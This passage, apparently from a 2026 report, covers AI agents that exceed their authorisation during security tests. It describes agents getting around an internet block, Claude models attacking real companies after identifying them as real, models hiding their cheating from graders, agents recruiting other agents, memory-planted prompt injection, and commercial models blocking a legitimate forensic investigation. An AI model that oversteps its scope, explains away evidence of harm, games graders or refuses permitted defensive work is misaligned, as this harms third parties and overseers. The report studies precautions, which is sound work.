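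AISI noticed the activity through its general security monitoring and ended all the runs within an hour. It now requires a justification each time for internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. It is also checking that each task has a solution and reviewing past tests for similar behaviour.

### Three more organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The runs used a test environment belonging to Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

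In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it identified the system as real but continued the attack. In a separate run, Mythos 5 considered whether its plan would harm real people, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model broke into a third organisation, then identified the target as real and stopped.

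Anthropic is somewhat encouraged by the newest model's behaviour, but accepts that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. The model had also scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one before it stopped, which would get a penetration tester into serious trouble.

The three disclosures describe quite different failures:

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Allowed on purpose | Open by mistake |
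| What agents knew about it | They had to break out to get it | They had it | Their instructions said they had none |
| Who first noticed the activity | Hugging Face | AISI | Anthropic, up to three months later |

Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, isn't directly comparable with AISI's one in 12. AISI counted every run of one exercise in which an agent acted outside its scope, while Anthropic's count covers many different tests and only the runs in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Neither figure predicts how often an agent would leave the scope of a commercial test. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions, which suggests that similar incidents may have gone unreported.

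In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By the end of August, it was describing them and the AISI incident as a security failure together with two faults in the models (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The faults were motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its target is real, and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task.

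Training may be part of why agents exceed their authorisation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. OpenAI likewise found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as it trained the prototype. A client who hires a testing firm can't inspect how the firm's model was trained, so protection has to come from the test's own controls.

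### Agents misled by what they read

An agent reads text that its operator didn't write, such as web pages, files and the output of other programs. If that text contains instructions, the agent may follow them. The risk is greater in penetration testing because the owners of the systems being tested, or previous intruders, may have reason to mislead the agent.

The review of 111 studies that Markovic summarises includes one in which an attacker used web content to plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory. The instructions remained there in later sessions and when the agent visited other websites. This is a drawback of the permanent records that advocates of structure recommend, since an agent that kept nothing between sessions would also lose the attacker's instructions.

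The summer's incidents show that the misleading text may come from another agent. OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the causes of the Hugging Face attack, because they drew in agents that had been working on separate tasks. At AISI, one agent left public messages inviting others to collaborate. No outsider was manipulating anyone in either case. Agents would therefore need more than a rule to distrust outsiders, because the messages came from agents much like themselves.

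### Whether cheap attempts favour attackers

A run of GPT-6.2 Astra against AISI's hardened network cost a median of $168. Cheap agents are usually said to favour attackers, because at that price an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to close every route. The counterargument is that the defender can buy the same runs at the same price and use them first.

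A simple model illustrates how much it could help a company to run an agent before an attacker does. Suppose a network has ten weaknesses, any of which would let an attacker in, and each run of the agent has a 30% chance of finding each one. The company runs the agent several times and fixes everything it finds. An attacker then uses the same agent.

| Company's own runs | Attacker's chance of getting in with one run | With five runs |
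|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 40% | 78% |
| 10 | 8% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Twenty runs at $168 each would cost about $3,400, which is cheap for a penetration test. Real defenders can also give the agent their source code and a map of the network, which an outside attacker usually doesn't have, and they don't need to avoid detection. Intertek's *Putting Frontier AI to the Test* (2026) describes a month-long UK trial in which teams used the latest models to scan code at nine government organisations without attacking any network.

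However, the model assumes that the company's agent can find every weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's range showed that an older model may find no way into a network that a newer one can enter. Repeated testing helps only against attackers whose models are no better than the defender's, so it matters a lot who gets new models first.

It also assumes that the company fixes everything at once. Finding a flaw may cost a few dollars, but someone then has to confirm it, repair it and check that the repair doesn't break anything else. Agents have made the search much cheaper, but not all of this later work. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that years of "tech on the cheap" have left British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now uncover. Those organisations could already look for the weaknesses themselves, but many would struggle to fix them all. Attackers can avoid the companies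 that test themselves thoroughly and target the many that don't.

The reply is therefore right about the cost of searching but weaker on the cost of repair. Cheap agents probably help defenders who can fix flaws quickly, but help attackers when defenders can't. Kassianik and colleagues found that extra spending helped agents less in investigating an attack than in carrying one out, but Hugging Face had better results. An AI system flagged the intrusion, and other agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which the company says would usually take days.

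The NCSC responded to AISI's result on 1 December 2026, the day it was published. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risks. The NCSC advises IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, although none of its advice is new.

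The advice fits the simple model quite well. Taking a service off the internet means that an outsider's agent can no longer search for its weaknesses, including those that the company's own agent would have missed. Updating within hours gives an attacker less time to use a flaw after its discovery. This part of the advice also has the biggest drawback, because fast updates leave less time to check that they work.

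### Precautions and the evidence for them

Most of the evidence for precautions comes from incidents where they were missing, so it can show what went wrong but not that the precautions would have worked.

**Recorded authorisation.** An agent that finds a password can't know whether it is allowed to use it. The 111-study review proposes that, before trying a password, an agent should have a record of where it came from, who owns it, which systems it may be used on, when it expires and how the agent may test it. In the three-machine example, the record for the "reports" password would include whether the database is in scope. OpenAI's agents used credentials that strangers had accidentally left on the internet, which no client could have authorised. Software that checked each login against such a record could have blocked those logins, provided the agents couldn't bypass it.

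Written limits in the agent's instructions are simpler. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. With the instructions and scaffold from its Codex product, which tell the model to stay within bounds, the rate fell to less than 1% of its previous level. This is the strongest evidence for any of these precautions, but it's preliminary, and OpenAI changed the instructions and the scaffold together, so their effects can't be separated. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some attacks when an evaluator makes many thousands of runs.

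The wording of limits may also matter. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to write limits as instructions, such as telling a model not to use the internet. A statement that the model has no internet access can be false, and in Anthropic's three incidents it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as fictional parts of the test.

The reviewers warn against letting the same model carry out an action and judge whether it worked. The espionage campaign's useless passwords are one reason. A more worrying one is OpenAI's finding that its models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. A second model could be fooled in the same way if it reads only the first one's account. The check should use evidence that the agent can't edit, such as the target's own logs. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the records that its graders and monitors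 relied on.

**Measured clean-up.** The reviewers also want agents to restore every file, permission and setting they change, and researchers to measure how completely the agents do so. The incidents strongly support this precaution. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. A week after the Hugging Face attack, agents running on a different model found material left from earlier activity and used it to regain control of an internal system. AISI saw later agents reuse accounts that an earlier agent had left. If a tester leaves such things behind, the client may be less secure than before the test.

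OpenAI found that longer runs led to more overstepping, which suggests that a budget cap also limits risk. But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in on AISI's range cost about $50, so a cap low enough to prevent serious harm would also prevent much useful work. Making sure that a task has a solution may reduce the risk more. Anthropic and AISI have both adopted this check for their tests, but testers can't do this on a client's network, where nobody knows whether there is a way in. The agent needs permission in that case to report that it found nothing.

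**Human approval.** The espionage group's operators approved their agent's work at a few important points and spent minutes for every few hours it ran, so this kind of approval needn't slow an agent down much. A legitimate tester could use the same points to check that the next step is in scope. Approving every action is no longer realistic when agents act every 12 seconds for days. OpenAI's answer is to have a second model review risky actions and block them or ask a person. In a test on records of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI already understood, the second model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

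People don't always make the right decision either. The software maintainer was right to reject the agent's code, but OpenAI's on-call staff had an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. The staff had to recognise a kind of event that had hardly any precedent, whereas the maintainer had one piece of code to judge.

### Restricted access and what refusals cost

Developers also try to prevent misuse by restricting their most capable models, or versions without safeguards, to approved users. Checking users' identities is more reliable than trusting what they type, since the espionage group got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be security testers.

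Developers' restrictions on their models can delay attackers, but perhaps not for long. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without such restrictions, lagged behind the best models by 6 to 10 months in the tests that AISI ran in 2025. The gap was smaller in later tests. AISI cautions that these results may not hold for more recent advances, such as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do hold, restrictions give defenders a few months' head start, which helps only if defenders use it to find and fix their weaknesses.

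Restricting access to models does little to prevent agents from exceeding their authorisation. All of the incidents described above occurred in tests by OpenAI, AISI and Irregular, which had legitimate access to models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic now also sets conditions on how approved users work, requiring organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to isolate and monitor those models.

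Much of the harm from refusals falls on legitimate users. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, they blocked its requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

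Hugging Face didn't estimate how much time it lost, and a smaller company might not have had the computers or the staff to switch. The problem also affects planned tests, as Kassianik and colleagues found before OpenAI verified their account. Verification works well for tests planned weeks ahead, but it's much less use to a company that has just discovered an intruder, unless it applied beforehand. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for approved security users only after the attack was over.
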